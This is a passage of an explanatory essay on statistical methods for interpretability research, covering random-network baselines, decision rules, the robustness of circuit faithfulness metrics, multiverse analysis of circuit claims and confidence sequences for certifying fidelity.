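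These failures are evidence for a different claim, that component effects in one network don't carry over to another. That could be true even if McCann had explained the first network perfectly.

McCann says the failures led to the paper's main hypothesis, that separately trained networks do the same computation in internal coordinates that differ by a rotation. A tool for splitting one network's internal values into features failed badly on the other networks. After McCann rotated their values to match the first network's, the tool worked nearly as well on them as on the first. But rotating a network's coordinates doesn't change the effect of removing a component, so a rotation can't explain the low correlations. The low correlations suggest that the networks also divide the computation differently among their components.

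### What a random network would score

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had run many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from neural networks. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, can look just as plausible after the network's weights are randomised. Sparse autoencoders, which split internal values into features, find apparently meaningful features in untrained transformers. Circuit searches and causal abstraction can also produce explanations of random networks.

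The paper proposes a test that puts this problem to use. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and records a score, such as the accuracy of a probe or the faithfulness of a circuit. Next, the researcher randomises the network's weights, repeats the whole analysis and records the new score, and does this B times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

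With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all of them to reach the 0.05 level. With 100, up to four can match or beat it. The threshold therefore comes from the random networks' results, so researchers don't have to guess what a meaningless result would look like.

One of the paper's demonstrations uses BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The researchers trained probes to tell from each layer's internal values whether a film review was positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT, although the later layers showed an upward trend. A researcher who had registered "better than guessing" as the threshold would have declared success at every layer, and could have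 done so even for a network that had learned nothing.

Random networks do well because much of the information is already in the words. A review that contains "awful" is probably negative, and a probe can learn to detect that word even after a random transformation. When the researchers trained probes to identify parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised copies. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, but the test gives no evidence that training put it there.

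The result also depends on what the researcher randomises. In another experiment, researchers used probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from the language model Pythia-160m. They randomised its layers but kept its learned word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words as input. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. This comparison tests whether the trained layers add anything to what the embeddings contain. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested whether training matters at all, which is a much easier test to pass.

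The paper calls even the harder version a low bar, because it doesn't help a researcher choose between two explanations that both beat random networks. In an example from an appendix, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. One researcher claims that the circuit is A alone, another that it is B alone, and a third that it includes both. If each ablates everything outside the proposed circuit by setting it to 0, all three circuits reproduce the network perfectly, so even a faithfulness threshold of 100% can't separate them.

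A different intervention can rule out explanations that include only one of the two nodes. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the B-only explanation predicts 0. Setting B to 1 refutes the A-only explanation in the same way. Only the explanation that includes both nodes predicts both results, so in this case the researcher needed a better test rather than a higher threshold.

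### Simulating a rule before relying on it

Bu and colleagues checked whether their own decision rule could have failed, though they didn't study the inside of a network. They built a chain of four language-model agents that solve a maths problem together. Each agent normally sees only the previous agent's message, so a mistake by the first agent can spoil everything that follows. They planted a wrong number at the first stage and tested whether accuracy recovered when the later agents could also see the original problem.

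Before running the statistical tests, they wrote a four-part "kill rule" for rejecting their claim. One part applied if the recovery gain was below 0.20 on at least two of the four language models they tested. The gain is the rise in accuracy after the mistake, as a share of the original chain's accuracy without it. No part of the rule fired. They write, "A rule that cannot fire carries no information", so they simulated the recovery-gain part to find out what would have triggered it.

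They repeatedly drew random samples from their real results, shifted the average gain to a value of their choice, and counted how often the rule fired:

| True gain | How often the rule fires |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 0.15 | at least 80% |
| 0.20 | 70.5% |
| The gains they measured (0.47 to 1.17) | 0% |

If showing the agents the problem had been useless, this rule would almost certainly have fired. When the true gain is exactly 0.20, the simulated firing rate of 70.5% is about right. If each of four models has a 50% chance of falling below the threshold, at least two of them will do so 11 times out of 16, or 69% of the time. A note in the paper wrongly gives the rate as about half, which would be right for one model.

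The simulation is also limited because, as the authors disclose, they had already tabulated the results for all four models when they fixed the plan. They had set the thresholds in a design document a day earlier, when they knew the results for one model. They don't call the plan pre-registered, and they list the thresholds among the things it doesn't protect. So although the rule could have rejected a useless intervention, the authors already knew that theirs wasn't useless.

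Another part of the rule was too likely to give a false alarm. It tested whether accuracy fell as more agents saw the problem, using three comparisons per model with a 5% error rate for each. If accuracy were flat, each model would have about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, and there would be about a 10% chance that two or more of the four models had one. The paper reports both figures.

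They also had a target for the chain to keep 90% of its accuracy after the planted mistake, but it kept 69%, by a measure based on the third-best eligible model. This target wasn't part of the kill rule, so the statement that no part of the rule fired is accurate, but readers need the results for both the rule and the target to know how the study went.

### When every prediction has to pass

A rule can also be too strict. Suppose a researcher registers six predictions and will accept the claim only if all six succeed. If the claim is true, each has a 90% chance of success, with the remaining 10% lost to small samples and other bad luck. If the predictions are independent, the chance that all six succeed is

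0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

The rule therefore rejects a true claim 47% of the time, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

Predictions about the same network usually aren't independent. If failures never coincide, the rule rejects a true claim 60% of the time. If all six predictions always succeed or fail together, it does so only 10% of the time, but then the last five add no information to the first. McCann's causal and predictive bars were met or missed together in this way in the comparisons across networks.

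A stricter rule makes a false claim less likely to pass. The next table compares three rules, assuming the predictions pass or fail independently. The last column is for a false claim that has a 50% chance of passing each prediction by luck, as when the prediction is only that some average will be above zero.

| Rule | True claim rejected | False claim accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All six must succeed | 47% | 1.6% |
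| At least five must succeed | 11% | 11% |
| At least four must succeed | 1.6% | 34% |

In their study of sign errors in mathematics, Agarwal and colleagues registered about six predictions for each of five language models. If they had required every prediction to succeed, only Llama and Phi would have passed. Qwen, which failed one prediction, would have received the same verdict as Gemma, which narrowly missed four.

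Bu and colleagues made the opposite choice, since each part of their kill rule required at least two of four models to fail. If a true claim has a 10% chance of failing on each model, such a rule rejects it about 5% of the time, compared with 34% if all four models have to pass. But a claim can also survive when it is wrong about one of the models.

Counting successes also treats every prediction as equally important. If a prediction follows strictly from the claim and the measurement is precise, a single clear failure should be enough to reject the claim, however many other predictions succeed. Requiring all six to succeed is a problem because a true prediction still has a 10% chance of failing.

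A researcher can often reduce the chance that a true claim fails by collecting more data instead of loosening the rule. For a true claim to pass all six independent predictions 90% of the time, each prediction needs about a 98.3% chance of success. With an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level, raising that chance from 90% to 98.3% takes about 65% more data. This is usually feasible when the data are prompts, but extra prompts won't help if the predictions fail because the metric was badly chosen.

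## Whether results survive a change of method

Testing more prompts doesn't fix a badly chosen metric, and a bad metric undermines a graded result as much as a pass-fail one. A researcher who reports a faithfulness of 0.87 and one who reports that the same circuit passed a threshold of 0.85 both assume that the score depends on the circuit alone. If an equally sensible way of running the experiment gives 0.40 or 1.30, the score also depends on the method, and readers can't tell this from either kind of report.

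### One circuit, many scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders kept published circuits fixed and changed the way they tested them. They broke the ablation procedure into six choices:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate whole components or single connections
- which values to put in their place
- whether to do this at every word or only at the positions the circuit specifies
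- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues' main example is the Mary and John circuit. Wang and colleagues obtained their score of 87% by replacing whole components outside the circuit with averages. But they had described the circuit as a set of connections, so Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the word positions the circuit specifies. The median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit usually preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because this version of the test best matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed. Scores fell when they used values from another prompt instead of averages, and fell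 again when they ablated at every word position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name.

A team that had registered a passing threshold of 85% could have passed or failed the same circuit, depending on the ablation method. A circuit that scored 130% would also have passed, although that score is twice as far from the full model's 100% as 85% is.

Choices that few people would think to register also changed the score. It rose as Miller and colleagues used more prompts to compute the averages. When John was the repeated name, it was higher for sentences beginning "When John and Mary" than for those beginning "When Mary and John". The score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after being converted to percentages. If the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is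 3.0 and 1.0, averaging first gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first.

The percentage for a single sentence can also become very large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2.0, the sentence scores 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found several outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without the outliers, the scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned as much as 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

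The zero point of the scale can also change with the method. Another of their tests used a circuit that helps a 2.8-billion-parameter model recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced everything in the model with averages, it was right about a third of the time, the same as random guessing. When they used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because the copied values pointed to the wrong sport. An accuracy of 33% is therefore no better than the baseline under the first method, but well above it under the second.

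Even in a network compiled from a program, which circuit is correct can depend on how researchers test its connections. Miller and colleagues show this using a network that computes the proportion of x's in a sequence. One of its connections carries only the position of each symbol, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's values with those from another input therefore changes nothing, but replacing them with zeros removes the position information and breaks the network, so the circuit needs the connection only under the second test. An earlier study had compared three automatic circuit-finding methods with the circuit that is correct for zeros, and all three fell short, but the methods used values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues compared them with the circuit that is correct for such values, after adapting two of them to work on connections, all three found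 it perfectly.

The ablation method helps determine what a circuit's score measures. If a researcher replaces activations outside the circuit with zeros in the Mary and John task, the circuit has to include the components that lead the model to predict a name. If the researcher uses averages from similar sentences instead, that information stays in place, and the circuit only has to select the right name. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* ties each score to a stated population of interventions for the same reason.

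### Different circuits from the same network

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied the search for a circuit as well as the test. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index:

J = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 72 of them, J is 72/128, or 0.56, which was also the average in their main experiment. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all, and repeated the search on each dataset. They tested three tasks on GPT-2 small and two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama circuits varied more than the GPT-2 ones, which is discouraging for efforts to explain large models this way.

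Newly generated prompts gave an average overlap of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual connections. But it isn't clear why resampling should lower the overlap so much more than new prompts do, since two resampled datasets should differ from each other about as much as two new datasets of the same size.

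Results changed most when the search settings changed. On the greater-than task, two versions of one method found circuits with 28 and 10 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Their overlap was 0.086, or three shared connections. Yet the circuits were almost equally faithful, giving a different answer from the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts. A pre-registered faithfulness threshold would have passed both or failed both, and a graded measure would have given them nearly identical scores even though they are very different explanations.

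The Mary and John results for the same model look worse, with two of the circuits sharing only one connection. But these results probably mean less, because every circuit in that comparison disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, and there is no reason to expect such poor circuits to resemble one another.

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. They stress that this threshold is tentative, and their own average overlap was only 0.56.

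Instability can come from noise due to small samples and fast approximations, which researchers can reduce. It can also occur because the network has no single correct explanation, which statisticians call non-identifiability. Even unlimited data would not fix that problem. Méloux and colleagues say that their results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes earlier work in which Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation of very small networks trained on true-or-false functions. They found several circuits that reproduced a network without error, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network in causal tests. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size.

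### Running every defensible analysis

In psychology, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* that researchers run their analysis on every dataset that reasonable processing choices would produce, and publish all the results. They applied this to a study of how fertility affects women's religious and political attitudes, and found that relying on a single dataset could mislead.

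The method has since spread to other fields. In *Multicurious*, a guide for several disciplines, Short et al. (2026) observe that researchers can usually defend such choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reanalysed a published study in many ways, and only a few of these analyses gave an outcome similar to the original. Decisions about how to model time strongly influenced the outcome.

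A multiverse analysis makes sense only if every specification tests the same question. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) says that if the questions differ, the spread of results may reflect a change in the quantity under study instead of uncertainty about how to estimate it. This condition is hard to meet in circuit research. If replacing activations with zeros tests a different task than replacing them with averages, a multiverse that includes both will show disagreement even when both analyses are right.

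### 7,561 statements about one behaviour

In August 2026, Mahale applied the idea to circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a single-author preprint. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems call for technical documentation of how a system reaches its decisions, and circuits are one possible source of evidence for it. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same statement if they used the same tool on the same system with different but defensible settings.

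The test case was again the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. Before the main run, Mahale registered a grid of seven kinds of choice, including the evaluation metric and the random seed, and took every option from a published implementation. Combining the options gave 15,840 specifications, of which only 7,561 produced a claim. Mahale discarded the other 52.3% under a rule fixed in advance, without repairing any failures. The losses were uneven, so some metrics are better represented than others in the remaining specifications. One of the seven search objectives in the software's documentation didn't run on the software's standard example.

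Mahale then used a fixed program, the claim map, to turn thousands of circuits into statements without adding more human judgement. For each circuit, the program fills in a structured statement modelled on Annex IV of the Act, including which part of the network the behaviour comes from and how large the circuit is. The same circuit always gets the same statement. Mahale rules out using a language model for this step. Lan and colleagues' call for auditable interpretability, by contrast, includes a tool that uses a language model to check written explanations against a list.

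Mahale measured disagreement in two ways:

flip rate = pairs of specifications with different statements / all pairs

modal share = specifications with the most common statement / all specifications

Suppose four of ten specifications lead to one statement, three to a second and three to a third. Of the 45 possible pairs of specifications, 4 × 3 + 4 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 33 lead to different statements, so the flip rate is 33/45, or 0.73. The modal share is 4/10, or 0.40.

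The real results were almost the same as in this small example. The flip rate was 73.2% (95% interval 72.5% to 73.8%), so two analysts who chose their specifications at random would file different statements nearly three times out of four. The modal share was 41.1%.

A flip rate makes results look less stable than the matching modal share does. If 95% of specifications gave the same statement, nearly 10% of pairs would still disagree. But a modal share of 41.1% is low, since even the most common statement came from fewer than half of the specifications.

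| Which pairs Mahale compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Pairs with the same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Pairs with the same circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Of the seven registered choices, the metric had the most influence, yet standardising it removed less than a fifth of the disagreement. Fixing the circuit size, which wasn't one of the seven, removed far more. Size results from the rule that decides which connections to keep, and it ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. Much of the 73.2% disagreement therefore comes from comparing very small circuits with very large ones. Even with size fixed, the 27.1% disagreement was above the threshold Mahale had registered for calling the statements unstable.

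### How the registered verdicts misled

One of Mahale's hypotheses was that the statements would differ more than the circuits' behaviour. Mahale measured the difference in behaviour as the share of examples that one circuit got right and another got wrong, which was 39.7%. The flip rate was 73.2%, or 33.4 percentage points higher. This exceeded the registered threshold of 10 points, so the hypothesis counted as supported.

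But when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the gap was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes. At five of those six it was negative, meaning the circuits' behaviour differed more than the statements did. Almost all of the pooled result came from circuits with 500 to 2,000 connections.

Pooling results across circuit sizes can create disagreement that doesn't exist within any single size. For example, if five specifications all give "small circuit, late layers" and five others all give "large circuit, whole network", the flip rate within each size is 0. When the two groups are pooled, 25 of the 45 pairs disagree, a flip rate of 56%.

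Fixing the size had also reversed Mahale's comparison with random circuits, in favour of the discovered ones. The full breakdown shows that this second verdict is too simple as well:

| Connections in circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
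| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Discovered circuits were more stable than random ones only up to 200 connections. Discovered circuits with 500 to 2,000 connections were less stable than random ones, because nearly all random circuits of that size got the same statement. At 5,000 connections and above, all the discovered circuits got the same statement too.

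The table also shows that the overall flip rate of 27.1% depends on which circuit sizes are included. The rate is an average over pairs, and a group with many specifications contributes far more pairs than a group with few. Circuits with 10,000 connections supply over a third of the pairs, and those pairs never disagree. Leaving out the two largest sizes and weighting the rest in the same way gives a flip rate of about 45%. An analyst who wants a circuit small enough to understand should expect a rate closer to 45%.

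This case only partly favours graded reporting, because the pooled gap of 33.4 points is itself a graded effect size and was as misleading as the verdict "supported". Mahale could also have registered a separate threshold for each circuit size. The breakdown by size exposed the problem, and a plan can require one whether or not it has a threshold. Registration also did some good here, because Mahale had to publish the pooled results and chose to print the breakdown beside them. In one set of comparisons, the groups were so small that the confidence intervals were invalid. Mahale gave those results without intervals, reasoning that picking a new method after seeing the numbers was the behaviour under study.

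### A pass mark for explanations

Mahale proposes that a company should be allowed to file a claim about a circuit only if the claim survives most reasonable changes of method. The company lists every choice that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option, and publishes its claim map as code. It then runs all the specifications. The claim is "filable" at a tolerance of α if

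modal share ≥ 1 − α

With a tolerance of 5%, at least 95% of the specifications have to give the same statement. For GPT-2 small, only 41.1% gave the most common statement, so it would need a tolerance of 58.9%, which no regulator would plausibly accept. The company must also report the flip rate, the discards and a breakdown of any pooled figure. An attraction of this rule is that regulators don't have to decide which analysis is right.

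*IPMAN* (2026), a paper on displaying multiverse analyses, quotes the method's inventors, Steegen and colleagues, as writing that a multiverse neither yields a single summary value nor implies a threshold for calling an effect robust. It adds that scholars tend to care more about the specifications behind the results than about the estimates as a set. On that view, Mahale's data are useful mainly for showing that circuit size and the metric drive the disagreement, and the 41.1% figure matters less.

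Whether a result passes also depends on who chooses the specifications. In the example with ten specifications, if the company adds five more that agree with the most common statement, the modal share rises from 0.40 to 0.60, even though nobody has learned anything about the network. Mahale's citation requirement makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because the literature contains many near-copies of the same metric.

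A vague statement also passes easily. If the claim map could only output "attention heads take part in this behaviour", every specification would agree. Something similar happened with the largest circuits: the claim map gave the same statement for all 2,692 of them. They would therefore be filable at any tolerance, but a person could hardly use a circuit with 5,000 or more connections as an explanation. A filability threshold also needs to require that the statement rule something out.

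Agreement between specifications also doesn't make a claim true, because all of them may rest on the same wrong assumption. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often report a score such as faithfulness without stating the assumptions that would make it evidence for a particular mechanism. For activation patching, one assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a normally inactive parallel circuit. They ask researchers to list such assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. None of the ten papers in their main audit had a section on such assumptions, and seven had neither a test that could refute the claim nor a partial check. They picked the ten papers deliberately, so the counts can't show how common the problem is.

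The proposal sets no pass-fail threshold, and it would take much less work than running 15,840 specifications. But a researcher who follows it can still choose to stress-test the assumption most likely to hold.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that two circuits can share few connections and still do the same computation. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their main task, the model reads a sequence of unrelated words that ends by repeating its first five words, and it has to copy the word that followed them the first time. The five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed control) differed only in how common the words were in the training data. Three searches per condition in each model produced 75 circuits.

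Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for the false impression that a model has a special mechanism for rare words. The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and had different connections, which could easily have given that impression. But connections found in only one frequency band also helped with words from the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between bands also indicated that the model represents rare and common words interchangeably in this task.

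To check that their method could detect a real difference, one team trained small transformers to follow two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for answering from memory. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, and the team's method then detected the difference in both the structure and the function of the circuits. They also calculated that their main test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller ones.

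Keeping every outgoing connection of the components in a circuit, instead of only the connections the search had selected, raised the circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In Miller and colleagues' tests of the Mary and John circuit, however, working with single connections raised the score. Researchers therefore can't use a standard correction to convert one kind of score into the other.

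If this account applied to Mahale's circuits, the different statements would be different descriptions of one mechanism. Mahale replies that interchangeable circuits should get the same examples right, and these didn't. Any two circuits agreed on about 60% of examples, but some agreement happens by chance. Two circuits that are each right 70% of the time, on unrelated examples, will agree on 58% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

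kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015.

I don't think this settles the matter, because many of the circuits were bad. Their accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, roughly increasing with size, and a third of the specifications gave circuits with only ten connections. A circuit that picks the right name 51% of the time is hardly doing the task, so two such circuits have no shared mechanism to find. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. Kappa would then be 0, yet both could contain the same mechanism and differ only in their rare mistakes.

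Bayat Makou and colleagues had better circuits to compare. In most of their models, the circuits found by their search method recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from a popular faster method recovered only 2% to 15%. A fairer test of Mahale's reply would use a threshold to exclude circuits below some minimum accuracy, then compare the rest at each size.

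Even if all the good circuits share a mechanism, a company would still have a problem with its filing, because the statements in Mahale's study are about where in the network a behaviour comes from and how large the circuit is, both of which vary. A statement about what the circuit computes might be more stable, but Mahale's claim map doesn't test that.

The 73.2% comes from one author, one small model and one task. The registration is a dated entry in Mahale's own public repository, which also contains a script that recomputes the main figures from the raw results. Mahale considers the flip rate a lower bound because the software lacks some defensible options, such as a newer ablation method, but adding an option would lower the rate if most of its specifications gave the most common statement. The rate could be higher or lower in a larger model.

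Mahale has also registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model of similar size with a different architecture, and the criteria for deciding whether the result holds. According to the preprint, Mahale had not yet run the replication and will report the outcome in a revision, whatever it is.

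## Rules that combine a threshold with an interval

A researcher can publish a graded estimate and still pre-register a decision rule that compares the threshold with the whole confidence interval instead of the estimate alone. Suppose the threshold for faithfulness is 0.90. If the 95% interval runs from 0.92 to 0.97, the circuit passes. If it runs from 0.80 to 0.88, the circuit fails. If it runs from 0.86 to 0.94, the result is inconclusive.

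This rule prevents most contradictions between replications. The two teams that measured 0.89 and 0.92 would have intervals of about 0.85 to 0.93 and 0.88 to 0.96, so both would report an inconclusive result. When the true value is exactly 0.90, each team has a 2.5% chance of passing and a 2.5% chance of failing. They would therefore reach opposite verdicts about 1 time in 800, compared with 1 in 2 under the plain threshold.

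However, this rule often gives no verdict on good circuits. With the same standard error of 0.02, a circuit with a true faithfulness of 0.94 passes the plain threshold 98% of the time, but its whole interval lies above 0.90 only about 52% of the time. Raising that to 98% would require four times as many sentences.

### Showing that two things are about the same

Sometimes a researcher wants to show that a difference is too small to matter. To do this, the researcher fixes an equivalence margin in advance, and two things count as the same for the purpose at hand if they differ by less than that margin. Ideally, the margin is based on the smallest effect that anyone would care about.

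Suppose a researcher wants to replace a slow method of finding circuits with a fast one, and sets the margin at 0.03 of faithfulness. The methods count as equivalent if the whole interval for the difference lies between −0.03 and 0.03. But the researcher probably won't mind if the fast method is better, so it only has to be non-inferior, meaning the interval rules out its being worse by 0.03 or more.

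If the interval for the slow method's lead runs from 0.005 to 0.022, the slow method is better by an ordinary significance test, because the interval excludes zero. The two methods are also equivalent by the registered rule, because the whole interval lies within the margin. A reader who sees the interval can tell why both are true. If the interval ran from −0.05 to 0.02, the fast method would be non-inferior but not equivalent, because it could be better by as much as 0.05, which is more than the margin allows.

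Researchers usually read these verdicts from a 90% interval, which leaves a 5% risk of error at each end.

### Declaring what the score is about

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* applies interval rules to interpretability. Amir Asiaee, who works in biostatistics at Vanderbilt University, published it in the August 2026 proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

The researcher first declares which inputs and interventions the claim covers and how often each kind occurs. In one of Asiaee's experiments, an intervention replaces some of a network's internal values with those produced by a different image. If each value has a 10% chance of being replaced, the claim is about mild disturbances. A claim about severe disturbances, where the chance is 50%, needs separate evidence.

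Next, the researcher chooses a score that ranges from 0 to 1. For a simplified version of a network, the score measures how much its output differs from the original's under matching interventions, and fidelity is 1 minus the average score. For a patch, the score is the recovery, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

This clipping lowers the average from 0.90 to 0.75 when half the sentences have a recovery of 1.30 and the other half 0.50, because the overshoots no longer cancel the shortfalls. But a circuit with a recovery of 1.30 on every sentence gets a perfect score, even though it exaggerates the model's preference.

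If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval around the measured average:

half-width = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Here δ is the chance of error that the researcher will accept. The formula assumes only that the tests are independent draws from the declared population and that every score lies between 0 and 1. Turned around, it gives the number of tests for a chosen half-width:

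n = ln(2/δ) / (2 × half-width²)

For a half-width of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this is ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689 / 0.005 = 737.8, so the researcher needs 738 tests. Halving the half-width to 0.025 raises the requirement to 2,952 tests. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.40, an interval based on the normal distribution would need only about 246 tests for a half-width of 0.05, but it relies on an approximation that can fail in small samples.

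### Why repeated checking breaks an ordinary interval

The calculation with 738 tests holds only if the researcher looks at the result once, at the end. In practice, researchers often watch the results come in. If the interval just misses the threshold after 500 tests, they run another 100 and look again, and they stop when it clears. Each extra look raises the chance that the interval clears the threshold by luck.

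*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) measures how often repeated testing produces false positives in simulated surveys about political candidates, where the true effect is zero. Each of the 1,000 simulations applies an ordinary test at the 5% level after every tenth respondent, from the 100th to the 2,500th. About 35% of the simulations produce a false positive at some point. Nearly all of them would if the 241 checks were independent, but successive checks share most of their data. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that the error rate of this procedure eventually reaches 100% if the sample can grow without limit.

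A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, and Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it by the requirement

P(the interval contains the true value at every sample size) ≥ 1 − δ

An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen beforehand. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes a sequence of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size. This guarantee holds however often the researcher checks the results and whatever their reason for stopping. In the simulated surveys, the false positive rate of a test based on these intervals stayed below 5%.

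Asiaee's simplest confidence sequence divides the permitted error among all possible sample sizes. The interval after n tests uses Hoeffding's formula with

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

in place of δ. These shares add up to exactly δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The price is a wider interval. After 738 tests the half-width is 0.109 instead of 0.05, and getting down to 0.05 takes 4,172 tests. Better constructions are available. Howard and colleagues describe one that is never more than twice as wide as an ordinary interval over a huge range of sample sizes.

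Confidence sequences still require some planning. Many have a setting that makes them narrowest near a chosen sample size, and *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* warns that choosing this setting after seeing the data voids the guarantee.

### Betting against a value

Asiaee also uses a narrower sequence based on a method by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas. *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023) notes that one can understand the method as building up wealth in a game.

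For each possible value m of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with $1. Before each test, the gambler bets on whether the score will be above or below m, and the capital then changes:

new capital = old capital × (1 + λ × (score − m))

The number λ sets the size and direction of the bet. It can depend only on earlier results, and in this version it stays between −0.5 and 0.5. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The researcher therefore discards every m against which the gambler has reached $20, and the values that remain form the 95% interval.

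Suppose the researcher wants to rule out a recovery of 0.90. With λ at 0.5, a score of 1.00 multiplies the capital by 1.05, while a score of 0.60 multiplies it by 0.85. If every score is 1.00, a gambler who keeps λ at 0.5 from the first test passes $20 after 62 tests. Asiaee's version starts with λ at 0 and gradually raises it to 0.5, so it needs 64. The Hoeffding sequence needs 889 tests for the same scores, because its width doesn't depend on how much the scores vary.

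To certify a recovery of at least 0.90, the researcher keeps sampling until the lower end of the interval reaches 0.90. If the budget runs out first, the verdict is "not certified", whether the interval contains 0.90 or lies wholly below it. A researcher who wants to report those two cases as separate outcomes also has to check whether the upper end is below 0.90.

The average score tends to be a little too high at the moment of stopping, because the interval is often pushed over the threshold by a run of good results. The interval remains valid, so it is safer to quote than the average.

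The guarantee covers one claim chosen in advance. A researcher who tests many components and reports the best one can keep the guarantee by dividing δ by the number of components. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a fixed-sample Hoeffding interval with a half-width of 0.05 would then take 1,732 tests per head instead of 738.

The method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they reweight the results. If they test one kind of intervention twice as often as the declared population requires, each of those results counts half. But in Asiaee's trials, searching for failures didn't save any tests on average. Random sampling took a median of 88 tests to show that one poor simplification had a fidelity below 0.70, while a sampler that learned from earlier failures took 118. Random sampling took a median of 1,217 tests to certify a borderline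 simplification at 0.90, and the learning sampler took 3,800. Each median comes from only five runs.

### Digits under mild and heavy swaps

Asiaee first tested simplified versions of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Four methods shrank one of the network's layers from 512 units to 64, 128 or 256 by removing or merging units.

When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, none of the 12 versions could be certified at a fidelity of 0.90. The best had a fidelity of 0.689 with a half-width of 0.046, so all 12 intervals lay entirely below the threshold. These intervals rule out a fidelity of 0.90 for every version, which a result of "not certified" alone would not do.

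With a 10% chance of swapping, six versions passed. The version that had scored 0.689 now scored 0.990, and the betting sequence certified it after 64 tests. The simplified network had not changed, so a certificate that omitted the swapping rate would be close to meaningless.

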